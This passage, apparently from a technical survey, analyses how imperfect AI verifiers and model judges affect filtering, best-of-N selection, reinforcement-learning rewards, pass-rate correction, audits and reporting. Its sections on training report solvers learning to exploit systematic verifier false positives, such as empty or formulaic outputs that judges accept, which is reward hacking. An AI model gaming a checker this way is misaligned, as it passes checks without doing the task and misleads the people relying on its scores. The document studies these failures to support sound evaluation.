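| Solver's success rate on the problem | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 97.7% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 82.6% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 34.5% |
| 1% | 4.8 | 4.6% |
| 0% | 5.0 | 0% |

Even on a problem the solver can never solve, the verifier accepts a solution after five attempts on average. If the solver succeeds on 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of writing at least one sound solution in 100 attempts, but the first solution the verifier accepts is sound less than 5% of the time.

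Suppose a solver has 1,000 problems and gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If it writes one solution to each problem, the verifier accepts about 541, of which 109 (20%) are flawed. If the pipeline instead keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution to every problem, about 489 of the 1,000 accepted solutions are flawed, including 477 on the harder problems, even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

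A filtered dataset is therefore least reliable on its hardest problems, which are often the ones its developers most wanted solutions to. Keeping every accepted solution from a fixed number of attempts per problem gives hard problems less weight, but about 95% of the accepted solutions to the hard half would still be flawed. Giving hard problems extra attempts restores some of that weight.

The formula requires the verifier's error rates on the specific problem, which can differ from its average rates. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Being stricter on hard problems raises precision only if it reduces the verifier's acceptance rate for flawed solutions by a larger factor than its acceptance rate for sound ones.

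### Picking the highest score

If the verifier gives scores, a pipeline can draw $N$ attempts and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem depends only on the solver's success rate and the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of sound solutions accepted against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient.

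When $N$ is large, the winner nearly always comes from the very top of the score range, so what matters is how many of the top-scoring attempts are sound. On the ROC curve, this depends on the slope $m$ at zero false positives, which is the ratio of $TPR$ to $FPR$ as both approach zero. As $N$ grows, accuracy tends towards

$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p+(1-p)}.$$

Raising the threshold when sampling attempts until one passes brings accuracy toward the same limit. The exception is when the verifier scores some sound attempts above every flawed one, which lets accuracy reach 100%.

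Consider two verifiers that both accept 95% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones at their usual threshold. As A's threshold rises, the two acceptance rates fall in proportion, so their ratio stays at 4.75. At B's strictest threshold, it still accepts 50% of sound solutions but only 0.5% of flawed ones, a ratio of 100. With straight lines joining these points on the ROC curve, the accuracies are:

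| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 10% of attempts sound | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Limit for large $N$, 10% sound | 34.5% | 91.7% |
| Limit for large $N$, 1% sound | 4.6% | 50.3% |

With two attempts, accuracy depends on the area under the whole curve, which is similar for A and B. With many attempts, only the part of the curve near a false-positive rate of zero matters. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, results at small $N$ are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. In their experiments on one grade-school word problem, accuracy was almost the same with several verifiers up to $N=3$ and then diverged. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that the ROC curve and the solver's coverage of good solutions together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

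The part of the curve near zero is also the hardest to measure. In a test with 300 flawed solutions, B's strictest threshold would accept one or two, far too few to distinguish a ratio of 100 from one of 30. A stricter threshold also takes more computing. When 10% of attempts are sound, B needs about 18 attempts per accepted solution at its strictest threshold and 3.6 at its usual one.

Choosing the answer with the highest verifier score can work well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Iyengar compared selection methods using published answers by Llama-3.1-70B and an aggregate score built from many weaker verifiers. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for choosing among answers that model judges had accepted. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about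 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge (46% to 49%).

### Several checks with shared errors

If the errors of the verifier in the running example were independent from one check to the next, requiring a solution to pass three checks would raise precision from 35% to 92% when 10% of attempts are sound. A flawed solution would pass all three with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, and a sound one with probability $0.95^3$, or 86%.

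Errors on repeated checks are rarely independent, because a flawed solution that passes one check is usually more convincing than average. In Han's model, where each flawed solution has its own chance $\alpha$ of passing, the false-positive rate after $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$. Suppose $\alpha$ averages 20% and follows a beta distribution, and two verdicts on the same flawed solution have a correlation of 0.3. The second check then accepts 44% of the flawed solutions that passed the first, and the third accepts 57% of those that remain. The false-positive rate is 5.0% after three checks and 2.3% after five, compared with 0.8% and 0.03% if the errors were independent.

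In Han's own example, half the solutions are sound, and every sound solution passes. Each check accepts 30% of flawed solutions on average, and the checks' errors again have a correlation of 0.3. Assuming the checks are independent understates the share of flawed solutions among those that pass by a factor of 3.3 after three checks and 20 after five.

Some flawed solutions may pass the verifier every time. If these make up 5% of all flawed solutions, repeating the check with the same verifier cannot push the false-positive rate below 5%. If 10% of attempts are sound, precision then cannot exceed 69%.

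Extra checks can lower precision when they also reject sound solutions. In another of Han's examples, precision peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20. Very few sound solutions pass nearly every time, so the later checks remove them faster than they remove the remaining flawed ones.

Han tested the model only on synthetic data generated from its own assumptions, so the correlation of 0.3 is not a measurement of any real verifier. In these tests, two verdicts on each of many flawed solutions were enough to estimate the correlation at 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. Estimating the share of flawed solutions that always pass is much harder. With five verdicts per solution, Han could barely distinguish solutions that always pass from ones that pass 97% of the time.

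Grayzel's results for three open models on 1,000 Olympiad-level proofs show how much real judges' errors overlap. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 of 659 | 277 of 341 | 0.815 |
| At least two of three accept | 107 of 659 | 311 of 341 | 0.744 |
| All three accept | 45 of 659 | 265 of 341 | 0.855 |

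All three models accepted 45 of the same flawed proofs. If their errors were independent, we would expect only about three, given their individual false-positive rates of 10%, 18% and 28%. Some of the 45 may be sound proofs that the human graders failed by mistake, and good judges would all accept those.

Most of the benefit of unanimity came from including the strictest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Requiring the other two models to accept a proof as well removed 18 more flawed proofs and 12 sound ones. The majority vote was less precise than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, because the two more lenient models could outvote it.

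On 600 proofs held back from the analysis, the unanimous rule agreed with the human graders about as often as the other combinations did, although Grayzel had expected it to agree most often. It was still more precise (0.861 against 0.776 for the majority). When a pipeline samples until something passes, precision usually matters more than the sound proofs lost, since another attempt can replace them.

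Majority voting also makes a verifier more likely to accept a flawed solution if that solution passes most individual checks. Iyengar tested this with eight model judges, calling one at random each time. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so precision barely changed. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the final answer was then correct 4.8 percentage points more often.

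Judges can also exchange reasons instead of voting. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), several models independently listed the defects in a solution. Then either the models debated these defects or another model call consolidated them. On Hard2Verify's competition mathematics, a jury of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judging alone, by up to 12 points of Balanced F1, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. The jury apparently still scored below GPT-5.4, which reached 83.9 alone.

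The improvement came mostly from finding more errors, since Opus alone had missed 37.5% of the flawed steps. Three copies of one model presumably share many blind spots, so the result suggests that much of what a single run misses is random. The scores don't measure how many flawed solutions the jury would accept if it were used as a filter.

### Random errors in the reward

When a verdict serves as a reward, the effect of false positives depends on whether the solver can learn to produce them. Suppose first that it can't, because the verifier errs at random, at rates that depend only on whether the solution is sound. The average rewards for sound and flawed solutions then differ by Youden's index, $J$. A common training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem. This comparison cancels any reward common to sound and flawed solutions,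 leaving a signal proportional to $J$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share $q$ of the solver's attempts at a problem that are flawed:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so its sign determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, the solver improves. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. At $J=0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The researchers randomly corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

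Selection depends on the ratio of $TPR$ to $FPR$, while this training signal depends on their difference, $J$. Verifier B's $J$ is about 0.5 at its strictest threshold and 0.75 at its usual one. The strictest threshold is much better for filtering solutions to hard problems, but it would train a solver more slowly if the verifier's errors were random.

In theory, random errors only delay learning, but with a fixed training budget they also lower the final result. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model that Rad and colleagues trained reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. At $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

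Tolerance for random errors varies a lot between models. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, where $J$ is still 0.4.

The theory also doesn't explain why training on completely random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the training amplified useful behaviors the Qwen model already had or helped it recall test problems it had already been trained on. A higher benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was accurate.

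### Errors the solver can learn to produce

Real verifiers often err systematically, accepting the same flawed solution every time and rewarding it as much as a sound one. Dorner and colleagues analyse training that penalises the solver for departing from its original behaviour. If the verifier always gives the same solution the same verdict, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal solver produces only accepted solutions, in their original relative proportions. Sampling from the original solver until a solution passes gives the same distribution. So if the verifier in the running example always accepts the same 20% of flawed attempts at a problem, and the solver originally got the problem right 10% of the time, the optimally trained solver gets it right 35% of the time.

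Actual training can do better or worse than this, because it changes the model's general habits. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to add and subtract decimals. With a correct verifier, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to 90%.

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

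Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One version of the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about training step 50 of 500, its false-positive rate had risen to nearly 100%. Almost every attempt then received the full reward, so further training did little to make the models more exact, and their accuracy stalled.

The researchers then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier had a lower false-positive rate at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A test on a fixed sample would have ranked the two verifiers in the wrong order.

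Other versions accepted any solution with a particular surface feature. The outcome depended on how common the feature was at first and whether solutions with it were usually better or worse than average. With one harmless feature, accuracy plateaued at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. Another feature came with a bad way of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell to 0.6% as the model adopted it. Rare features that appeared in worse solutions tended to disappear, because the model also received correct rewards that discouraged them.

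Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one on some training steps. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the faulty verifier's false-positive rate usually rose to 100%, because the models learned to combine the rewarded feature with correct reasoning.

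The errors in these experiments were artificial, but similar failures have occurred with real verifiers. Some model judges accept empty or formulaic outputs, and Gupta and Joshi report that solvers trained with such judges have learned to produce them. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed this way.

Other natural false positives did little harm. In a study with incomplete unit tests, wrong programs that passed raised the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on separate tests, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps. Presumably the solver found no general way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

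A verifier's accuracy on a fixed sample only roughly predicts how training will go. In one of the reviewed studies, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a solver worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. In another, a verifier much more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained solver by only 0.8 points. These results may not generalise well, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a solver used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a solver in training will produce false positives it can exploit, but they found no study that measured this directly.

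## Correcting, auditing and reporting a verifier in use

Correcting a verifier's pass rate for its known error rates can give an accurate estimate of how many of a solver's solutions are sound. The correction relies on those error rates staying the same, so experts have to keep checking them.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the verifier in the running example accepts 62% of a solver's output. Solving the earlier formula for its pass rate, $y = FPR + (TPR-FPR)\,x$, gives the share $x$ of that output that is sound:

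$$x = \frac{\text{observed rate} - FPR}{TPR - FPR} = \frac{0.62-0.20}{0.95-0.20} = 0.56.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that raw pass rates are too high for weak solvers and too low for strong ones, so correcting them can lower or raise the result. For the verifier in the running example, the raw pass rate is accurate when 80% of solutions are sound, because false positives and false negatives are then equally common and cancel out.

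The corrected figure also gives the verifier's precision. The verifier accepts 95% of the 56% of solutions that are sound, which is 53.2% of all solutions. Since it accepts 62% of all solutions, about 86% of those it accepts are sound. The formula can't identify which accepted solutions are flawed.

Now suppose the false-positive rate has risen to 40% without anyone noticing. The correct calculation is $(0.62-0.40)/(0.95-0.40)$, so only 40% of the solutions are sound, and precision has fallen to 61%. Anyone still using the old rate would report that 56% of the solutions are sound. The pass rate is 62% in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal the change.

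### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of expert grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected figure. With $y$ for the observed pass rate, $n$ for the number of verdicts, and $m_f$ and $m_s$ for the numbers of flawed and sound solutions behind the two error rates, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+(1-x)^2\,\frac{FPR(1-FPR)}{m_f}+x^2\,\frac{TPR(1-TPR)}{m_s}\right].$$

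For the corrected 56%, this gives the following 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Solutions used to measure the error rates | 10,000 verdicts | Unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | ±1.3 | 0 |
| 500 sound, 500 flawed | ±2.8 | ±2.5 |
| 50 sound, 50 flawed | ±8.0 | ±7.9 |

With only 100 graded solutions, running the verifier on millions of ungraded ones barely narrows the margin of error. The margin also grows as Youden's index $J$ shrinks, because the correction formula divides every error by $J$.

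Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 grades are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The observed pass rate and the false-positive rate in that example are both 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If half the solutions were sound, 200 grades would give an interval about 18 points wide.

Very small samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's accuracy on missing titles was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also fails if a verifier accepts everything, because its pass rate then contains no information to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch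 of customer transactions in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the uncertainty well. Its judge decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, and had been right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. To get an interval for the corrected figure, the researchers repeatedly redrew both the papers and the judge's two error rates at random and recomputed the figure each time. They also state their main assumption, that these error rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

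### When the error rates come from other solutions

That assumption is often wrong when the error rates come from a different solver. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

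| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with the same rates for both models made the estimate much worse, and the resulting interval clearly favored the wrong model. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. When the rates were measured separately for each model, the interval no longer clearly favored the wrong one, but a $J$ of 0.09 is so low that the result is almost uninformative.

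Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in $J$ between the two models, with an interval, before applying the same error rates to both. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing error rates, but a small one is not enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost tied. Comparing both error rates is safer, because $J$ can be similar for two models even when their false-positive rates differ.

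A comparison can also be inconclusive after correction. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for one corrected difference between experimental conditions included zero, so the paper does not use that difference as a headline result.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. Experts grade a small random sample of the current solutions, and the average difference between their grades and the verifier's verdicts becomes the correction:

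$$\hat x = \text{pass rate on all solutions} + \text{average of (grade} - \text{verdict) on the sample},$$

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

Suppose the verifier accepts 62% of 10,000 solutions, and experts grade a random 200 of them. The experts pass 108 (54%), while the verifier accepts 120 of the same 200 (60%), including 18 of the 92 flawed ones. The verifier's acceptance rate in the sample is 6 points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%. The experts' grades alone would give 54%, because the sample was by chance slightly worse than the whole set. Using the verifier's verdicts also reduces the margin of error from ±6.9 points to ±4.8. Without them, experts would have had to grade about 410 solutions to reach that margin.

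A refined version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they predict the grades poorly. In theory, with the best weight, it is never less precise than using the expert grades alone. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead and estimated the lead at 14.9 points. The interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

The two methods fail under different changes. If the 200 graded solutions came from an older batch in which 90% were sound, false positives would make up 2% of that batch and false negatives 4.5%. Prediction-powered inference would add the 2.5-point difference and give 64.5% instead of 56%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 56% if the error rates hadn't changed. With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is the safer choice because it makes no assumption about the error rates.

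When a verifier's verdicts are combined with expert grades, the number of expert grades needed depends on the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and grades, which is the Matthews correlation when both are pass or fail. With unlimited verdicts, each expert grade provides as much information as at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ expert grades used alone. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

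For the running verifier, the factor is about 2.4 when 56% of solutions are sound. It falls to 1.5 when 95% are sound, because the verifier is then wrong slightly more often than the solver. This seriously limits how far a verifier can replace experts at the frontier, where solvers are strongest and expert grades cost the most.

The savings also apply only to the pass rate. In the example, the verifier had accepted 18 of the 92 solutions that the experts found flawed, so the interval for its false-positive rate still runs from about 12% to 29%.

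Sometimes the raw verdicts are not worth correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than having experts grade a random sample of the same size. If the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the estimate to be more precise, even with unlimited verdicts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough.

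Newer work tries to use expert time more efficiently. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to calculate how many human ratings a study needs, and assigns more of them to the kinds of items where the model predicts human ratings poorly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that human sampling could shrink towards zero with a perfect judge, but some has to continue because real judges can't reproduce every human judgement.

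### FUSE and the attempt to do without labels

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, combine several verifiers without any expert grades. Their method infers each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the verifiers. If two verifiers' errors are independent, the covariance of their verdicts is

$$C_{12} = x(1-x)\,J_1J_2.$$

With three verifiers, $C_{12}C_{13}/C_{23}$ equals $x(1-x)J_1^2$, so we can use the covariances to tell which verifiers are better. A similar calculation using all three verdicts together gives $x$. Combining these results with each verifier's pass rate then gives its false positive and false negative rates.

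This requires more than half of the verifiers to be better than chance. It also requires the verdicts of any three verifiers to be independent given whether the solution is sound, so a flawed solution that one verifier accepts must be no more likely than other flawed solutions to be accepted by another. Three identical copies of a bad verifier would violate this assumption, and the method would rate them as perfect because they always agree.

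The researchers don't expect real verifiers to meet the independence condition. FUSE therefore chooses a threshold for each verifier that brings the covariances as close as possible to what independence would produce. It uses the resulting error rates to estimate how likely each solution is to be correct, then trains a weighted combination of the original scores on those estimates. A poor fit proves that the verifiers are dependent, but they may also be dependent when the fit is good.

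FUSE does well at choosing among many attempts. On GPQA Diamond, with 100 attempts per question by Llama 3.3 70B, its choice was correct 64.4% of the time. A plain average of the verifiers' scores reached 57.6%, and a competing method that used answer keys for 5% of the questions reached 64.1%. On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, FUSE reached 54.3%, only 2.2 points above a random choice. The subset excluded questions that every attempt got wrong.

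These results concern picking the best attempt, so they don't show how many flawed solutions FUSE would accept if used as a filter. There is good reason to doubt its error estimates for that purpose. The three open models in Grayzel's test shared far more false positives than they would have if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. FUSE may weight verifiers well, but users still need expert grades to find the false-positive rate.

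### Choosing a threshold from the use

If a verifier gives scores, the best threshold for accepting a solution depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one flawed solution in a training set does as much harm as nine sound ones do good, the developers should accept only solutions that are at least 90% likely to be sound. In a search for new results, missing a discovery may be worse than wasting many hours reading flawed solutions, which justifies a much lower threshold.

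Verifier B from the previous section shows the trade-off. Out of 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are sound, its two thresholds give:

| | Usual threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions accepted | 95 | 50 |
| Flawed solutions accepted | 180 | 4 or 5 |
| Precision | 34.5% | 91.7% |
| Solutions accepted per sound one | 2.9 | 1.1 |

A team whose experts read every accepted solution would probably choose the usual threshold. A team filtering training data, with nobody to catch the 180 flawed solutions, would usually do better to use the strictest threshold and sample more solutions to replace the sound ones it rejects.

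*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* is about the first case. It sets a limit on the share of sound solutions the verifier may reject, then looks for the verifier that lets through the fewest flawed ones. If a share $b$ of candidates is sound, the number experts must read for each sound one they receive is

$$1+\frac{(1-b)\,FPR}{b\,(1-FNR)}.$$

The paper's method, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from checking them, based on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. Successive model calls read the whole solution and smaller pieces of it, and list possible errors. A validator then checks each possible error 16 times, voting each time on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score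 reaches the threshold.

The table shows the false-positive rates with GPT-OSS-120B when the verifier could reject at most 5% of sound solutions. The baseline takes 16 votes on the whole solution.

| Test set | Sound / flawed | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 / 163 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 / 59 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

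On average, OSVerify cut the number of flawed solutions sent to experts by 46%, or by 57% with the trained validator. If 10% of candidates were sound, experts would read about 5 solutions for each sound one instead of 7, at the FirstProof-Eval rates.

The researchers chose these thresholds using the same solutions on which they reported results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The samples are also small. With 35 sound solutions, a 5% limit allows only one rejection.

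In another test, closer to real use, the researchers set the threshold on 100 sound solutions to other Putnam problems. To be 90% confident that the true rejection rate for sound solutions was at most 5%, they could allow only one of the 100 to be rejected. With this 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 sound ones, while voting could not reject any. With a 10% limit, OSVerify rejected 47 of the flawed solutions and voting rejected 17. This is good evidence that OSVerify is better than voting on competition problems, though 2 rejections out of 50 sound solutions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

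The researchers also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints. It found a mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. Whether those papers count as flawed depends on the standard. Journal editors would want the mistakes fixed, but rejecting all 11 as failed discoveries would have been wrong.

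The same procedure works for training data with the roles reversed. The developers set a limit on the false-positive rate and choose the threshold on flawed solutions. For a 1% limit at the same 90% confidence, they need at least 230 flawed solutions with no false positives. The same false-positive rate gives lower precision on hard problems, so the limit has to be stricter there.

The best threshold for a reward in reinforcement learning is less clear. Gupta and Joshi found that some studies advise putting precision first while others advise maximising $J$. Putting precision first makes more sense if the solver can learn to exploit the false positives, and maximising $J$ makes more sense if the errors are random.

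### An audit schedule

An audit needs random samples of both accepted and rejected solutions, graded by experts who can't see the verdicts. Suppose the verifier accepts 62% of solutions and the experts grade 100 from each group. If the verifier's error rates are unchanged, about 14 of the 100 accepted solutions will be flawed. If its false-positive rate has doubled to 40%, about 39 will be, a difference large enough for this sample to reveal.

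The sample of accepted solutions matters most when the verifier filters training data, but the sample of rejected solutions matters more in a search for discoveries. In such a search, sound solutions may be so rare among the rejected ones that 100 random checks usually find none. It then takes less work to check for false negatives by adding solutions already known to be sound, preferably written by the same solver, to the verifier's queue.

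Some changes call for an audit straight away:

| What has changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prompt, settings or threshold | Rerun the verifier on stored solutions that experts have already graded, then audit new ones |
| Solver | Measure both error rates again on the new solver's solutions |
| Mix of problems | Reweight the rates by subject and difficulty, and grade new solutions in any unfamiliar group |
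| Nothing known | Audit at fixed intervals, such as every 10,000 solutions |

A solver keeps changing during training, so it needs audits at fixed intervals of training steps. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In the runs that collapsed onto empty outputs, the behaviour became established within about 170 steps. An audit at the end of training would have come too late, but reading 20 accepted solutions every 50 steps would be enough to notice a failure this severe.

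The team should also decide in advance when to stop using the verifier. Suppose the team can accept at most 25% flawed solutions in a training set. If exactly 25% were flawed, the chance of finding 17 or fewer in a sample of 100 would be about 4%. The team could therefore keep using the verifier only if experts find at most 17 flawed solutions in the sample.

The running verifier, with 14% of its accepted solutions flawed, would fail this test by chance about one time in six. After a failure, the team can pause, grade another 200 accepted solutions and continue if at most 62 of all 300 are flawed. This second test raises the probability of approving a verifier at the 25% limit to at most about 8%. If the team instead kept drawing new samples until one passed, it would eventually approve a bad verifier.

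If the verifier fails again, the team should stop adding its accepted solutions to the training set and set aside those accepted since the last successful audit. The team can use the verifier again after changing the threshold or model, once it has passed a new audit on fresh solutions.

### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report on a verifier should contain. It compares the list with the protocol Gupta and Joshi proposed in October 2026 and with an imagined announcement: "Our verifier reached 90% agreement with experts on 1,000 solutions."

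| What to report | Gupta and Joshi's protocol | The imagined claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier version, prompt, settings, threshold and any reference | Mostly | Missing |
| Solver, problems and how the solutions were chosen | Requires the trained solver's own outputs | Only the number of solutions |
| Standard of soundness, experts' qualifications and their agreement with each other | Requires audited reference labels | Only "experts" |
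| Counts of all four outcomes | No | Missing |
| False-positive and false-negative rates with intervals | Yes, or $J$ with an interval | Missing |
| Base rate in the test and in use, with the resulting precision | No | Missing |
| Whether pass rates are corrected, and with which error rates | No | Missing |
| Date of the last audit, what triggers the next one and the stopping rule | Requires error rates at the start and end of training | Missing |

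Gupta and Joshi wrote their protocol for studies that train a solver, so it includes several items missing from this list: deliberate attempts to fool the verifier, the rate of invalid outputs, a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and results from more than one model family. Anyone using a verifier as a reward should report these too. But they let studies report $J$ instead of the two error rates, which would hide a fourfold difference in false positives between the running verifier and the strict one.

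Fiedler's checklist also includes explaining which sources of randomness a report's intervals cover and, when $J$ is low, making a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever method gives the best result.

In the imagined claim, 90% agreement on 1,000 solutions means the verifier made 100 errors. If 500 of the solutions were flawed, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If only 100 were flawed, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, since a verifier that accepted everything would also reach 90% agreement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that with 90% agreement, the raw pass rate can be 10 points too high or too low. Raw pass rates could therefore rank two solvers wrongly unless their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points.

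Suppose the developers then publish the counts. The verifier accepted 840 of the 900 sound solutions in the test set and 40 of the 100 flawed ones. Its false-negative rate is 6.7% (5.1–8.5%), and its false-positive rate is 40% (30–50%). On the test set, 95% of the accepted solutions were sound. If the verifier has the same error rates on harder problems, where 30% of solutions are sound, half of the solutions it accepts will be flawed.
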